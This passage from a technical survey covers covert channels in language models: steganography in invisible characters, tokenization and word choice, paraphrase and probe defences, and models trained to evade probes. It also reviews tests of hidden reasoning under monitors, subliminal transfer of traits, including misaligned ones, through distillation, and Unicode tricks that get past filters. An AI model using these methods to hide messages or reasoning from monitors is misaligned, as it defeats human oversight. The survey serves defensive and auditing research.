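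The position of the dots mattered too. In the problems with two facts, Brauer and colleagues copied only the 12 filler positions where they could most often detect the first fact, and got 93% of the improvement in rank that they got from copying all the filler. The other 41 positions had little effect.

### Recovering the hidden values

If the dots hold intermediate results, an auditor with access to the network may be able to read them. Brauer and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers. For a vector h at one layer and position, it gives a probability for every vocabulary entry v:

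p(v) = softmax(U · norm(h))(v),

where U is the output matrix and norm is the model's final normalization step. For DeepSeek V3 with two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts and failed to add them.

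That analysis requires knowing the right values in advance, which an auditor wouldn't. The researchers therefore built a second procedure that needs no correct answers and no training. It subtracts the average probability p̄(v) over all examples, which removes tokens that appear regardless of the problem, and adds up the rest:

S(v) = Σ [p(v) − p̄(v)],

where the sum runs over the filler positions and the second half of the layers, and includes only the highest-scoring tokens at each point. A separate language model, the judge, then receives the 50 tokens with the highest totals and guesses which values the model was working with. It sees neither the question nor the answer.

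| Problem | Model | Correct values in the top two tokens | Correct values in the best judge's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact and a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

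These figures cover only problems that the model answered correctly. For two facts, both numbers had to be right.

A judge can infer the number 74 from a list that contains pieces of the word "tungsten", even if it doesn't find the number there. When the researchers removed everything except numbers from the lists for two facts, the judge's accuracy on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3% to 36.4%, about the same as without a judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, accuracy was still 39.2%. The judge therefore mostly used related words to choose among the numbers in the list, but sometimes worked out the values from context. The equations are a cleaner test because their made-up variable names offer no such clues. On these, the judge added almost nothing to an already high rate.

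Brauer and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems like these, where each intermediate result is a single number or name. The logit lens can miss information that doesn't correspond to vocabulary entries, and a plan or an intention to deceive may not appear as one recognizable word. The models also had no reason to hide their work. The study didn't test models trained to evade this kind of reading, which might spread their computation out or make it resemble something harmless.

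An auditor who wants to read the network's internal vectors also needs an accurate log. If only the text was saved, the auditor must re-encode it and run the model again, and the new tokens may differ from the original ones. For the addition model, re-encoding would merge the three positions where the carries developed into one, so the auditor would be examining vectors that the original computation never produced.

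## Messages hidden in ordinary-looking text

Unlike a row of filler dots, which looks odd, a text that makes perfect sense can carry a second message that only a prepared receiver can extract. Steganography, as this is called, lets two models, or a model and a person, exchange messages that people watching the communication do not notice. It relies on an agreed code, unlike the unintended transfer of traits between models through training data.

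### Three carriers and their capacity

To hide a message, the sender needs a choice that ordinary readers ignore. If the sender can choose among N acceptable versions of a text and the receiver can tell them apart, the choice carries at most

C = log₂ N bits.

A text with 1,024 possible versions, for example, can carry at most 10 hidden bits. When a text allows several independent choices, the numbers of versions multiply, so the limit in bits is the sum of the limits for each choice.

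Invisible characters are the simplest way to hide a message. There are kᵐ possible sequences of m characters from a set of k, so one sequence can carry m log₂ k bits. The marks for detecting training had 32 characters from a set of 121, enough for about 221 bits. The visible text doesn't limit m, so a short sentence can hold a long message.

The choice of tokenization can also carry a hidden message. The word "cat" has four tokenizations in the toy vocabulary, so choosing one of them can encode 2 bits. The abstract of *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations and could in theory carry more than 880 bits. Most of those token sequences would look very strange to anyone who saw the token IDs, so a sender who wanted to avoid attention would have far fewer to choose from.

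The third carrier is the choice of words. A place in the text where k words would do equally well offers log₂ k bits. If the sender also wants each word to appear as often as the model would normally produce it, the average capacity of that place falls to the entropy of the model's probabilities,

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where the sum runs over the possible next tokens.

GPT-2 gave " one" a probability of 0.98 in the proverb, which left almost no room to hide a message. An opinion piece is harder to predict, so it has much more room than a quotation or a multiplication table.

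| Carrier | What both parties must share | Upper limit in bits | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | The meaning of each character | m log₂ k for m characters from a set of k | Deleting the characters |
| Tokenization | The tokenizer, a code and access to the token IDs | log₂ of the number of tokenizations | Decoding and re-encoding |
| Word choice | A code for words, and in some schemes the model, the prompt and a key | The sum of log₂ k over all places with a choice | Rewriting the text |

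### What re-encoding removes

Re-encoding turns every tokenization of a text into the canonical one, so the receiver sees only one version and the channel's capacity falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A service that passes only text between its agents therefore closes the channel completely, without needing to detect hidden messages. The channel stays open between programs that exchange token IDs, and within a single run, where a model continues from its own tokens.

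A message hidden in word choice survives re-encoding, which changes the tokens but not the words. Invisible characters also survive re-encoding with nearly all tokenizers.

### When sender and receiver split the text differently

Re-encoding can still accidentally damage a message hidden in word choice. Many schemes choose words token by token according to the model's probabilities, and the receiver has to recompute those probabilities from the text. This works only if both parties have the same tokens. In an example from *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025), the sender's model generates "no" and "body" as separate tokens, but the receiver's tokenizer turns the resulting text, "nobody", into a single token.

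From that point on, the receiver computes probabilities for a different sequence, so it can decode the rest of the message incorrectly too. *TI-StegoAlign* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined 29,979 transmissions. In 45.3% of the cases with inconsistent tokens, at least three more bit errors followed the first.

Yan and Murawaki measured how often this happens by generating 1,000 texts at each of several lengths with three models, one each for English, Japanese and Chinese. The table shows the share of texts that had different token IDs after being tokenized again.

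| Tokens generated | Llama 2 7B (English) | Swallow 7B (Japanese) | Qwen2.5 7B (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

The tokens responsible make up less than 0.6% of all tokens at every length, but longer texts are more likely to contain one. If each token had an independent 0.2% chance of causing a mismatch, 55% of 400-token texts (1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰) would contain at least one mismatch. The rates are much higher than those Dong and Qin measured for mathematics answers, probably because open-ended writing gives a model more chances to pick an unusual token.

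Many mismatches are also temporary, though the share depends heavily on the model and tokenizer. A token may not survive re-encoding if the text stops there, but the next token can complete a word or a multi-byte character and restore the match. Of the tokens that caused a mismatch when generated, 88% in Qwen2.5 and 82% in Swallow no longer did so at the end of the text. In Llama 2 the figure was only 9%, partly because the model often generated start and end markers that caused lasting mismatches.

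Even so, a random 128-bit message could not be correctly extracted from about 10% of texts generated by Llama 2, 7% by Qwen2.5 and 5% by Swallow. Yan and Murawaki eliminated these errors by excluding in advance the tokens that would cause them, so accidental corruption is not a reliable defence against hidden messages.

Watermarks have the same problem. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider builds into generated text, usually by favouring certain tokens, so that a detector can recognize the text later. After re-encoding, the detector may score tokens that the model never chose. A few wrong tokens do less harm here than in a hidden message, because the detector adds up evidence from the whole text instead of extracting each bit. Yan and Murawaki's repair for watermarks checks whether a mismatch is still there a few tokens later and, if it is, goes back and draws a different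 token. Overall, this made the watermarks easier to detect.

### StegoGuard-LM: a test of detection and rewriting together

A defender has to change a text's words to stop a message hidden in word choice. Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested how well this works when a detector decides which texts to change, in *STEGOGUARD-LM*. They had Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B answer 20 prompts four times each, at lengths of about 64 and 256 tokens, producing 160 source responses. They then tried three ways of hiding a message in each response.

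| Channel | What the receiver needs | Message length |
|---|---|---|
| Token choice | The source model, its tokenizer, the prompt and shared settings | 1 bit per token |
| Synonyms | A shared word list and the places where it applies | 1 to 4 bits |
| Invisible characters | The meaning of the characters | 8 bits |

Of the 480 attempts, 423 succeeded, and the receiver could read all of these messages in full before any defence was applied. Most of the failures came from 52 responses with no suitable word to replace. The main comparison uses the 104 responses that could carry all three kinds of message. Each has one clean version and three with messages, which makes a matched set of 416 texts.

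The detector computed 17 statistics for each text, mostly from the probabilities two small language models assigned to its words, and combined them into a score. A small Gemma 2 model paraphrased the flagged texts. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters, and a simple program removed all format characters from any text that contained them. Invisible characters were the control channel, because a fixed rule should stop them every time.

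Dimgba and Williams compared changing every text with changing only the texts a detector flagged. They tested two detector settings, one that balanced missed messages against false alarms and one that aimed to flag only 1% of clean texts. They counted a message as stopped if the receiver could not recover it in full.

| Out of 104 texts | Every text changed | More sensitive detector | Low-false-alarm detector |
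|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean responses altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The control worked at every setting. Removing format characters had no effect on the other two kinds of message, which confirms that each carrier needs its own defence.

For synonyms, the collapse from 103 to 1 came entirely from the detector. The protection that a system provides is a product:

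share stopped = share flagged × share of flagged messages that rewriting breaks

At the low-false-alarm setting, the detector flagged one of the 104 synonym texts, and rewriting that text broke its hidden message. A better rewriter would not have broken any more messages, because the rewriter never received the other 103 texts.

Given one text with a hidden message and one clean text, the detector scored the one with the message higher 98.6% of the time when the message was hidden in token choice, but only 72.5% of the time when it was hidden in synonyms. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A synonym message changes a few ordinary words, which probably leaves the text's statistics almost unchanged. The combined figure for all three channels was 90.4%, which obscures the detector's weakness on synonyms.

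The more sensitive setting caught far more synonym messages but altered 35 of the 104 clean responses. This tradeoff would be much worse in real traffic, where hidden messages are presumably rare. If one response in 1,000 carried a synonym message, the system would alter nearly 500 clean responses for every message it stopped.

How much harm this does is unclear. In a subset of 48 clean responses, the system rewrote 16. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.96, where 1 means identical, and the lowest score was 0.92. These scores came from an automated measure, which can miss a changed number or a broken line of code, and no human reviewed the rewritten texts.

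Randomizing the rewriter brought no clear benefit. In a small four-round test, senders that could switch channels delivered more than those that could not, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A receiver that fails to recover a whole message may still recover part of it, but 49.6% of the bits extracted from rewritten token-choice messages were correct, about what guessing would give.

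The strong results for paraphrasing also apply only to codes that depend on particular words. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) reports that messages carried by a text's ideas survive paraphrasing better than those carried by keywords.

### Looking for the secret inside the network

An auditor with access to the model can check its activations for signs of a hidden message. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) studied a case in which an institution runs an open model on its own computers to protect sensitive data, but someone has already fine-tuned the model so that its public answers carry secrets from its prompts.

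Output statistics are a poor way to detect a model fine-tuned to hide messages, because harmless fine-tuning also changes word probabilities. Westphal and colleagues calculated that hiding 10 bits per token could require an average KL divergence of only about 0.026 from the original model, well within the normal effect of fine-tuning. That figure is a theoretical minimum for one assumed set of probabilities, and the models they trained hid only one bit per token.

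They therefore put known secrets into prompts, recorded the network's vectors while it answered, and trained probes to recover the secrets. The original model also holds traces of a secret it has just read, so the evidence is the difference between the two models. In the last layer, probes for individual bits generally reached 95–100% accuracy in the fine-tuned models and about 60% in the originals. Training these probes requires knowing the code. Probes that predict the secret's embedding don't require this, and they also separated most fine-tuned models from the originals.

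Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, extended the method to five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how detectable a secret is at each layer as

q = average of |cos(f(h), φ(S))|,

where f(h) is the probe's prediction from the internal vectors h and φ(S) is the embedding of the true secret S. To protect harmless fine-tuned models from false accusations, they flagged a model only if q was outside the original model's normal range at every layer they examined. A linear probe and a small neural network each missed one model, but together they flagged all five.

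Further training against the linear probe then let all five models escape both probes. Detection returned when the researchers used prompts that shared one sentence pattern and differed only in topic. They argue that the evasive models had mixed the secret with incidental variation in wording, and that a fixed pattern leaves little variation to mix it with. Detection therefore depends heavily on the choice of test prompts, and a model also trained against narrow prompts might escape again.

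These probes are suitable for auditing a model before use. An auditor needs the model's internal vectors, the original model for comparison, and test secrets with known content. The method can't show whether a particular answer from a commercial service contains a message.

### Do deployed models hide messages by themselves?

Researchers built all the channels described so far, either by controlling how the software picked words or by training models to hide secrets. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether 34 models could hide messages when simply asked to, with their separate internal reasoning switched off where possible. In an initial screening, no model could reliably write a message in invisible characters or spacing, although Graves had found that several models could read invisible text with the help of a tool.

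Claude Opus 4.5 hid eight single digits in its word choice without error in every trial. In the main test, which also included longer numbers, no model correctly hid a sequence of 16 or more digits.

Hidden reasoning is harder, because the model has to solve a problem in the same text that hides its reasoning. Karpov asked five models to solve one problem secretly while answering an unrelated question. He counted a success only if the answer was right, a monitor noticed nothing, and the model failed on the same problem both without reasoning and with filler tokens. The success rate was usually zero and never exceeded 11% for any model and type of problem. With Claude Opus 4.6, filler tokens worked on 128 problems where hidden reasoning didn't, and the reverse never happened.

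Training narrows this gap only partly. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on both skills. It learned to pass on given values almost perfectly within about a hundred steps. When it had to compute the values itself, its accuracy was still only 69% after 760 steps, compared with 50% for chance. It usually got the first value right and guessed from the third onwards, which suggests that it computed the early values internally and never used the hidden text as a scratchpad.

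A packing puzzle was the exception, because its answer lists many arbitrary attempts, which leaves the model many free choices. With instructions and examples but no training, GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the hidden problems this way, compared with 46% when it had to answer directly. The difficulty therefore depends on the visible task, and repetitive output with many arbitrary choices deserves more suspicion than ordinary prose.

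Schulz and colleagues state that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. They suggest three possible reasons: current training gives models little incentive to hide their reasoning, models have limited control over what they write in it, or hiding it is hard to learn. They also cite an experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which hidden messages emerged under reinforcement learning against a monitor. The lack of observed cases may therefore depend partly on how developers train their models.

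One direct check on a deployed model is to paraphrase its reasoning and see whether its answers get worse. If the exact wording carried hidden information, paraphrasing should destroy it. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well with paraphrased reasoning. The test covered only mathematics, and it could miss a code based on ideas, which paraphrasing preserves. It could also miss a message meant for someone else if the model did not use that message to reach its answer.

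Evidence from actual use is broader but less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight. It also ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing secret side tasks undetected, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A monitor that reads transcripts would catch an openly stated plan far more easily than a message hidden in the choice of a few synonyms, so a clean record is stronger evidence against open misbehaviour than against hidden messages.

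## Traits that pass between models through unrelated output

A trait can pass from one model to another, without any agreed code, if developers train the second model on text the first has written. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

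Distillation is training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour can pass to the student in the same way as a harmless trait, such as a fondness for owls.

### The experiment and its results

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

1. The teacher receives a system prompt about loving an animal, then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
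2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. The student, a fresh copy of the same starting model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without the teacher's system prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each, and count the answers that name the animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also found it when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. In the open model Qwen2.5 7B, the effect appeared for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. Nief and colleagues produced it for more animals in Qwen by changing the training settings. For wolves, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

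### Why the starting model matters

The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. The theoretical explanation concerns the student's first training step. Suppose that learning the trait moves the teacher's weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input. If Δ is small, the two outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output changes with each weight. With a squared-error loss and learning rate η, the student's first step is

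s = ηJᵀJΔ,

and its dot product with the teacher's movement is

Δ · s = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If Δ came from one training step on the trait, it points in the direction that reduces the teacher's error on that trait fastest. The student's step therefore can't increase that error, and usually reduces it, whatever the input was. The argument fails if the models start far apart, because the difference between their outputs then mostly reflects their different starting weights.

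*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this proof guarantees only the first step of training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed longer training in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit in training, yet it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

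At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's update with the direction that would improve its digit classification. The two directions agreed slightly on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of 0.0075. This weak agreement caused the transfer. When the researchers removed the shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

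*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to explain two other features of the digit experiment. The number of extra outputs limits how much information about the task can reach the student. Random noise works better than real images because it activates more of the network's internal directions.

### A single direction in the network

Language models are much larger than the digit network, and a second explanation describes what changes inside them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how the teacher's system prompt shifts its internal vectors on average:

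v = average of [h(trait prompt) − h(neutral prompt)]

Adding v to a model's internal vectors, a technique called steering, can produce the trait without the system prompt. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction v from the teacher while it wrote numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they steered the teacher with v instead of using the system prompt, the trait did pass. Training also gave the student a similar direction, and undoing that change removed more than half of the effect.

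This account also suggests why the models have to match. Adding v makes a model talk about cats, but it also changes which numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes the talk about cats but leaves the changes in the numbers. In a test with two model families, a model's own vector helped it predict the numbers it had written under the trait prompt, but vectors from OLMo 3 made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict.

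### Token entanglement

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed in 2025 that the link between owls and numbers lies in the output layer. There, each token's score is z(i) = w(i) · h, the dot product of its output vector and the network's final vector. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions, and at most 768 vectors can all be at right angles to one another. Many tokens therefore have to share directions. If h moves a distance ε along w(a), the score of another token b changes by

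ε w(a) · w(b) / ‖w(a)‖,

which is positive when the two vectors point in similar directions. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled. Their hypothesis has three steps:

1. The instruction to love owls raises the score of "owl" even while the teacher is writing numbers.
2. This also raises the scores of entangled numbers such as "087", so they appear more often in the training data.
3. The student learns to give these numbers higher scores, which raises the score of "owl".

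A made-up example with two dimensions and four tokens shows how this could work.

| Token | Output vector | Starting model, h = (0, 1) | Teacher, h = (1, 1) | Student, h = (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| cat | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 087 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 512 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The starting model chooses "cat" more often than "owl". The instruction adds the owl vector (1, 0) to h, which raises the score of 087 and leaves 512 unchanged. If the teacher can write only these two numbers, the softmax gives 087 a share of 60%, up from 40%. The student receives only the numbers. The smallest change to h that reproduces the new shares is (0.8, −0.4), which also raises the score of "owl" and lowers that of "cat". If the student must then choose between the two animals, it picks "owl" 69% of the time, up from 31%.

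Unlike in the example, a real network computes a different h for each context, and the student trains on numbers but answers a question about animals. Overlapping output vectors don't explain why a change learned in one context should carry over to the other. Blank and colleagues raise a related objection. Students never name the cat when asked for their least favourite animal, so they aren't simply saying "cat" more often.

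### Effects of prompting

Much of the evidence for entanglement comes from prompting alone, without training a student model. When Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7. For several animals, both methods worked or both failed, which Zur and colleagues took as a sign of a common cause.

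*Was it owl a dream*, an informal check on a small Llama model, points out a possible selection effect. If researchers choose the numbers whose scores rose most, those numbers will show a large rise even if the differences are noise. The author describes the check's results as inconclusive.

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, avoided this selection by testing 18 animals with all 1,110 number tokens of one to three digits in Llama 3.1. For each animal, the study correlated the similarity between the animal's and each number's output vectors with the animal's score after a prompt about loving that number. Similarity predicted the score only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter one.

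Velmurugan also copied the internal vector at the answer position from one number prompt into another and checked which prompt the animal's score then followed. On a scale where 1 means the copied vector fully controls the score, its coefficient halfway through the network was 0.04 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Much of the larger model's answer is therefore determined well before the output layer, which fixed output vectors can't explain.

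Tokenization caused a separate problem in tests of two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into digits. A three-digit number therefore needs three tokens, and its log-probability is a sum of three terms. Velmurugan tested whether numbers that became more likely under an animal prompt also made that animal more likely. Averaging over the tokens of each number and pooling all lengths gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.23. Adjusting for length changed these to −0.05 and −0.03, so the apparent link came from differences between short and long numbers.

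### Effects of training

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) tested entanglement in student models. The teacher was a copy of Pythia-410M, a small open model, trained to favour one token, such as " seven". The student was trained on random text to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except " seven". Its probability of writing " seven" on new prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5.

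Across the other tokens, the correlation between a token's similarity to " seven" and its increase in score was 0.44. Madl calls the correlation suggestive and relies more on interventions. Making the output vector of " seven" perpendicular to those of its closest neighbours reduced the transfer more than 500-fold, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Leaving the 100 closest neighbours out of the loss reduced the final probability from 0.49 to 0.03.

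This correlation can't be compared directly with Velmurugan's, because one describes score changes after training and the other describes responses to prompts. Madl's set-up also differs from the original experiment because its training signal still included the neighbours of " seven", which are closely related words like " eight" and " nine". When Madl tested number lists, the same mechanism was present but the effect was small, with a final probability of about 0.017.

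Other work also suggests that entanglement is not the main cause of transfer through number lists. Schrodi and colleagues found that a preference still passed to the student after they removed entangled tokens from the data. According to Nief and colleagues, the effect disappeared when Schrodi's team computed the loss without the few positions where the teacher's choice of token depended on its preference. Zur and colleagues themselves found that unlikely tokens played only a partial role. When they stopped GPT-4.1 nano from writing numbers with a probability below 5%, transfer of the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%.

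In Madl's experiments, the token preference passed just as well to a student built from RedPajama 3B, a separately trained model that shares only its tokenizer with Pythia. Models trained on similar text tend to place related words close together, so a token has many of the same neighbours in both models. Building the student from a different model therefore offers some protection against traits carried by number lists, but not against this kind of token preference.

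The vector and entanglement accounts may partly describe the same process. In Madl's student models, a shift along a single internal direction explained 99.5% of the variation in score increases across tokens. The network's inner layers produce the shift, and the output vectors determine which tokens' scores it raises.

### How general is the effect?

Most experiments on open models use LoRA. The number of directions in which it can change a weight matrix is called the rank, and Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks:

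| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming the wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues found the same in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3. With LoRA, only Blank and colleagues found the effect in Llama 3.1.

The system prompt mattered even more. The next table shows the share of answers naming the wolf at rank 8. The test prompt affects this share by itself, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

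| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested without a prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT's | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

In every column, the matching prompt gives the highest value. Nief and colleagues traced the effect to the tokens shared by training and testing. When they switched off the learned changes only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect vanished. With an empty system prompt, the trait depended on the special tokens and other fixed parts of the chat template, and training without a template removed it.

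These results make subliminal learning look fragile, but calling it a LoRA artifact is too general. The digit network and Madl's student models acquired traits when all of their weights could change. The strongest results on number lists come from OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public. LoRA is also common in commercial fine-tuning, so an effect limited to it would still matter in practice.

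### What reading the training data can miss

The original filter was already strict and let through only numbers in the right format. A person reading the remaining lists would find no mention of owls, because the trait affects only how often certain numbers appear. Filtering by content still removes explicit examples of bad behaviour, but a student trained on the filtered data may pick up the teacher's traits anyway.

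Madl also tested a more ordinary filter, a public list of 403 offensive terms. He removed the listed single-token words from the loss, but five of them still became a thousand to a hundred thousand times more probable in the student. Most of those five words' neighbours were not on the list. Rewriting the data is also unreliable. Madl cites Gisler and colleagues, who found that traits survived faithful paraphrasing, and Draganov and colleagues, who found that deliberately planted traits survived eleven data defences.

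Counting the numbers in a dataset can reveal more about the teacher model than reading them. Zur and colleagues compared how often each animal's entangled numbers appeared in different datasets, and could often tell which animal a teacher had been told to love. The method failed for some animals, such as the elephant, and it requires a list of candidate traits and comparable datasets.

### Audits that remain possible

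An auditor with access to both models could try to predict transfer before training. Madl's measure, called coverage, is the cosine between the student's first step s and the teacher's movement Δ. Across 54 versions of the digit experiment, its rank correlation with transfer was 0.95. But coverage did no better than chance at predicting the transfer of token preferences in a Qwen model, and no measure Madl tried reliably predicted transfer in language models.

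Token preferences are much easier to find after training. Madl compared each student's token probabilities with those of students whose teachers had no special trait, and looked for the token with the most unusual increase. This scan almost perfectly separated students with a trait from those without one, and the right token was among the top five in all 32 students tested. An auditor can run the scan without knowing the trait in advance, then repair the output vector of the token it finds.

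The same scan is much less useful for behaviour that depends on the situation. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' false claims and left words of agreement and correction out of the student's loss. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, although the training prompts contained factual claims, so the data was not wholly unrelated. The scan detected a change, but there was no single token to repair. The audits Madl tried also missed a harmless stand-in for a hidden trigger.

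Auditors can still test the student's behaviour directly, but the results depend on the prompts they use. In the wolf experiment, the model trained with ChatGPT's system prompt gave the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's. Tests therefore need to include the system prompt and chat template from training as well as those planned for use. Developers can also record which model wrote each part of the training data and which starting model that writer came from, because the text may not show either.

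## Cleaning and logging text at the system's boundaries

Filters, guard models, main models and logs often work from different versions of a message. A service can prevent much of this by cleaning text once, as it enters, and giving every program the result. A reasonable order of steps is:

1. Save the raw bytes.
2. Decode them as UTF-8, and reject or visibly replace anything invalid.
3. Normalize the string with NFC.
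4. Remove or escape code points that have no proper use in this kind of text.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.
6. Flag words that mix scripts, but leave them as they are.
7. Give the same cleaned string to the filter, the guard model and the main model. Each model's tokenizer encodes it once, and later steps reuse those token IDs.

No standard prescribes this whole sequence for language models. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39; Davis and Suignard, 2025) sets out Unicode's official security rules for identifiers such as usernames and web addresses. Davis and Suignard point out that excluding a character from identifiers doesn't affect its use in ordinary text. Prompts are mostly ordinary text, so a service has to adapt the rules.

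### One message through all the steps

In the made-up message "Toys-Я-Us café 9 m² 👩‍💻", the raw é is an e and a combining accent with a zero-width space between them. A zero-width space is unlikely to appear there, but it tests the order of the cleaning steps.

| Step | Result | Code points | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save raw bytes | Log keeps the original | 25 | 38 |
| Check encoding | Valid UTF-8 | 25 | 38 |
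| Normalize | No change | 25 | 38 |
| Remove | Zero-width space goes, emoji joiner stays | 24 | 35 |
| Normalize again | e and accent become é | 23 | 34 |
| Repeat both | No change, so the loop ends | 23 | 34 |
| Check scripts | Flag on "Toys-Я-Us", no change | 23 | 34 |
| Tokenize | At most 34 tokens with a byte-level tokenizer | – | – |

The first normalization can't join the e and its accent, because the zero-width space separates them. If the cleaning stopped after removing that space, the string would no longer be in NFC, and any program that normalized it later would get a different string.

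The loop prevents this. It stops only when a pass changes nothing, so cleaning the result again can't change it either:

clean(clean(x)) = clean(x)

This property, idempotence, matters because services often clean text in several places. If a gateway cleans a message, the guard reads it and an agent framework then cleans it again, the main model may receive text the guard never saw. The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* attributes a security breach at Spotify to username cleaning that wasn't idempotent. Unicode's own tables for comparing look-alike characters also lacked this property in some cases before version 7.0, according to Davis and Suignard.

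AWS describes a similar problem in Java, which stores each tag character as a pair of 16-bit halves called surrogates. Removing one pair can bring two stray halves together to form a new tag character, so AWS repeats the removal until the text stops changing and also removes unpaired halves. UTF-8 forbids surrogates, but JSON, a common format for exchanging messages, can write them as escape codes made of ordinary characters. The encoding check therefore has to cover the decoded JSON string too.

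### Why checks come after changes

Changing text after a security check can defeat the check. A 2014 draft of the Unicode Consortium's security report gives the example of a gateway that looks for the word "delete". The gateway lets "deXlete" through, where X stands for a code point that is not a real character, and a later program silently drops the X, leaving "delete". NFKC normalization can also defeat an earlier check. *Unicode issues*, from unicodebook, notes that NFKC turns the full-width full stop and slash into the ordinary ones, which have special roles in file paths, and that people used full-width characters to get past security checks in 2007.

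Invalid bytes also need care. Some early decoders accepted UTF-8 sequences that were longer than necessary, so a filter that searched for a character's usual bytes could miss it. Unicode now forbids this. When a decoder finds an invalid byte, the 2014 draft recommends stopping with an error or inserting the replacement character U+FFFD (�). Deleting the byte would join the text on either side of it. Sivonen (2018), in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, also considered deletion more dangerous than either alternative. The IETF's *New Version Notification for draft-bray-unichars-06.txt* recommends rejecting or replacing problematic code points. Replacement loses information because different invalid bytes become the same symbol, so the original bytes can be recovered only from the raw copy.

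Silent deletion is dangerous mainly when a program has already checked the text, so this advice need not conflict with AWS and Graves's recommendation to delete tag characters. In the sequence above, the filter and guard read the text after the last deletion, and the raw copy preserves what the program removed. Replacing a zero-width space inside a word with � instead of deleting it would leave the word broken, so a keyword filter would still miss it.

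### Light or heavy normalization

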